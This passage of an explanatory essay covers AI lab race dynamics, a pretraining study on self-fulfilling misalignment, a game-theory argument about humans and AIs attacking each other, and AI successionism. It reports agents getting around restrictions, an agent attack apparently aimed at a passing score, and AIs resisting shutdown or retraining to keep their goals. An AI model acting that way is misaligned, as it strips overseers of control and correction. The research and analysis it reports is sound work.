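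Competitive pressure is one of the letter's main concerns. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as unable to slow down alone, because the others would overtake any company that did and the danger would remain. Altman reasoned similarly in 2015, when he treated other people's progress as fixed and asked only who should get there first. The letter's signatories, by contrast, want to change how other developers act.

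Governments had already shown that they could delay competitors. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities. But these measures restricted who could use finished models, and a company can continue its research while it waits for permission to sell.

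In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Coordinating on pace is harder because no company can do it alone.

OpenAI did stop some work without such an agreement. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models after agents had got around its restrictions. So a company can pause alone for a while, at least when its own systems have alarmed it. But short pauses are weak evidence of whether it could stay stopped while others caught up. METR reported Anthropic's speed-up in November, two months after Anthropic's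 chief executive called for restraint.

Fear therefore seems to have encouraged both competition and coordination. Worry about one rival encouraged Altman and Musk to start another laboratory, while worry about the race itself encouraged more than a thousand employees to ask for coordination.

### Machines that read about bad machines

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous robots and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. A model playing the part of an AI assistant might therefore behave like the AIs described in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

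In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four language models on different material about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first model was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed most documents that mentioned AI, along with stories about evil non-human minds such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they used ordinary text plus about 1% specially generated documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

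The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to the model's own values while appearing faithful to evaluators.

The generated documents covered situations from 2,671 of these questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents had not covered. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any further training.

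| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, and none on the questions the researchers had held back. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% means the model lost a weak preference for the acceptable action. Removing text about AI made a bigger difference, but the filter took out cheerful and neutral documents as well as frightening ones. The result suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes small models somewhat worse, but it doesn't show that warnings or horror stories are the cause.

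The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect. It also appeared on the held-back questions, which makes it less likely that the model had just memorised answers.

After this first stage, companies train models further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues did the same. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

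After the further training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train that behaviour away. But when they added such stories only towards the end of the first stage of training, the harm could last through the further training. They have no clear explanation for these patterns.

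The experiment has other limits. Choosing between two written options is not the same as carrying out a plan, and models this small could not manage the kind of deception people worry about most. Training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each condition several times. They also left out some kinds of further training that large companies now use. These results can't show whether science fiction had anything to do with the attack on Hugging Face. A simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to get a passing score.

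Even if text about dangerous AI does some harm, the results do not suggest that novelists or researchers should stop writing it. Developers could instead add documents like the ones that helped to the training data. Many of these described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so they covered both the danger and a better response to it. In this experiment, adding them lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by an average of two to four percentage points.

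### Expecting an attack

De Garis predicted that humans would fight one another over whether to build artilects. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, worry more about a fight between humans and the machines. They think present law makes such a fight more likely.

Under that law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system shares only 40% of the company's goals, the company would do better with a replacement that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch the system off or retrain it. A capable system would have a reason to resist, because it could not pursue its current goals after either one. Its resistance would give humans, perhaps including governments, a stronger reason to shut it down. The two sides end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than they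 could have been.

Suppose humans and the AI can each leave the other alone or try to disable it for good. The numbers are invented for illustration. The first in each box is how well humans do, and the second is how well the AI does.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for humans whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. This can happen without either side hating the other, and even a sincere wish for peace would not make peace the better choice.

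Salib and Goldstein consider threatening AIs with punishment, but a system that already expects humans to switch it off has little more to fear. They also consider giving it a right not to be switched off, but object that such a right helps one side only at the other's expense. In the example, it might move 1.5 points from humans to the AI whenever both are peaceful. The AI would then get 4.5 from peace, more than it could get by attacking. Humans would get only 1.5 from peace and could still get 4 by attacking, so they would be more tempted to attack than before. Humans also have no way to convince an AI that they will keep respecting the right as AIs become more powerful.

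They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. An AI might provide a treatment for cancer in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Each side would give up something it valued less than what it received. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach, but many small bargains would give both sides something to lose.

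Suppose the prospect of this future trade is worth 5 points to each side, but only if both are peaceful.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking a peaceful partner now brings 4 points instead of 8, so peace can last. Peace is not guaranteed, because anyone who expects an attack still does better by fighting.

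Let *p* be the probability that the other side will be peaceful. Keeping the peace is worth 8*p* on average, and attacking is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Peace is the better choice when 8*p* > 3*p* + 1, which means when *p* is above 20%. If each side becomes more than 80% sure that the other will attack, both attack, and both predictions come true. Fear alone can start the war in this version of the game, unlike in the first version, where trust could not have prevented it.

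The proposal depends on humans having something to sell. With these numbers, the AI does better by keeping the peace than by attacking only if trade is worth more than 1 point to it. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to remain useful for longer than many people think, partly through comparative advantage, but comparative advantage did not save Ana, the warehouse worker, once robots were plentiful. Humans could still sell land and energy, but an AI that was sure of winning could take those by force.

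How much an AI would lose by fighting also matters. If an AI became strong enough to get 10 points from a surprise attack, trade that brought its total to 8 would no longer deter it. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it next month would also have little future trade to lose. Salib and Goldstein compare their plan to trade between countries, which makes war less likely, but Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights would not prevent every catastrophe, and see them as a foundation for further laws that would place duties on AIs.

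Humans could also lose power slowly in peacetime. An AI with property rights could buy land and power stations, and courts would protect its purchases. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could then happen lawfully, which is a reason to restrict what AIs can own.

The strength of a game like this as evidence depends on its assumptions. Salib and Goldstein support one assumption by citing experiments in which existing AIs resisted attempts to change their goals. But the game treats humanity as a single player, although companies and governments often disagree, and treats AIs as a single player too. It shows how mutual fear could cause a war between capable, misaligned AIs and humans, but not that we are in that position now.

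### Giving up

Fear can also make people stop trying. In his October 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that thinking about AI creates painful mental conflicts, and that ideas which relieve the pain will spread whether or not they are true.

People who build AI want to think of themselves as good, but most of them know the arguments that their work is dangerous. They may also be sad that machines will make their skills unimportant, and frightened that everyone might die. Many grew up believing that technology makes life better, and nobody likes to be on the losing side of history. Believing that replacement is good would let them see themselves as heroes with nothing to grieve over, and believing that it is inevitable would let them think nobody is to blame.

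According to Kulveit, ideas that offer this relief are already in circulation. Some people dwell on human cruelty and stupidity, so that our disappearance seems a smaller loss. Others borrow the language of anti-racism and call it bigotry to prefer humans to digital minds. He says people can also find relief without successionism, by telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better if "the good guys" build AGI. Altman made a similar argument to Musk in 2015 about who should build it.

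Kulveit offers no measurements to support this hypothesis, but he predicts that the tension will be greater among people close to AI development and will grow as powerful AI gets nearer. Researchers could test the hypothesis by surveying AI workers over several years to see whether those who become more distressed go on to favour replacement more. A single survey would not be enough, because people who already liked the idea of a successor may be more willing to take a job in AI.

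One reader of Kulveit's essay on why successionism spreads objected that somebody could write almost the same essay about AI safety. People who warn of extinction can also feel heroic, and their ideas may spread because fear attracts attention. The reader thought it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about how ideas about doom spread. He believes successionism is false, but his account of why it spreads gives no reason to agree with him.

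In November 2026, Teslo described a resigned AI developer of the kind one might expect from Kulveit's argument. He casually told her that nobody could stop superintelligence "at this point". Many people she met put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and she writes that merely keeping humanity alive counts as an ambitious aim among them.

That low expectation may explain some of the appeal of handing control to a benevolent AI. The idea sounds quite good to someone who compares it only with everyone dying. It sounds much worse when compared with a future in which people still govern themselves, but someone who thinks that future is impossible will not make the comparison. He may then keep building AI because he sees no point in stopping, and his work makes the future he dislikes more likely.

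The developer fits Kulveit's theory only partly, because he had not persuaded himself that replacement was a triumph. One conversation also can't show whether fear caused his attitude. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were worried too, but they responded by asking for help. They may differ from him in believing that someone can still change the outcome.

People who warn that disaster is certain may discourage the effort that could prevent it. The danger could still be real. Someone who shouts that a theatre is on fire can cause deaths in the rush for the doors, even if the theatre is burning. It would be better to also explain how the disaster might be prevented.
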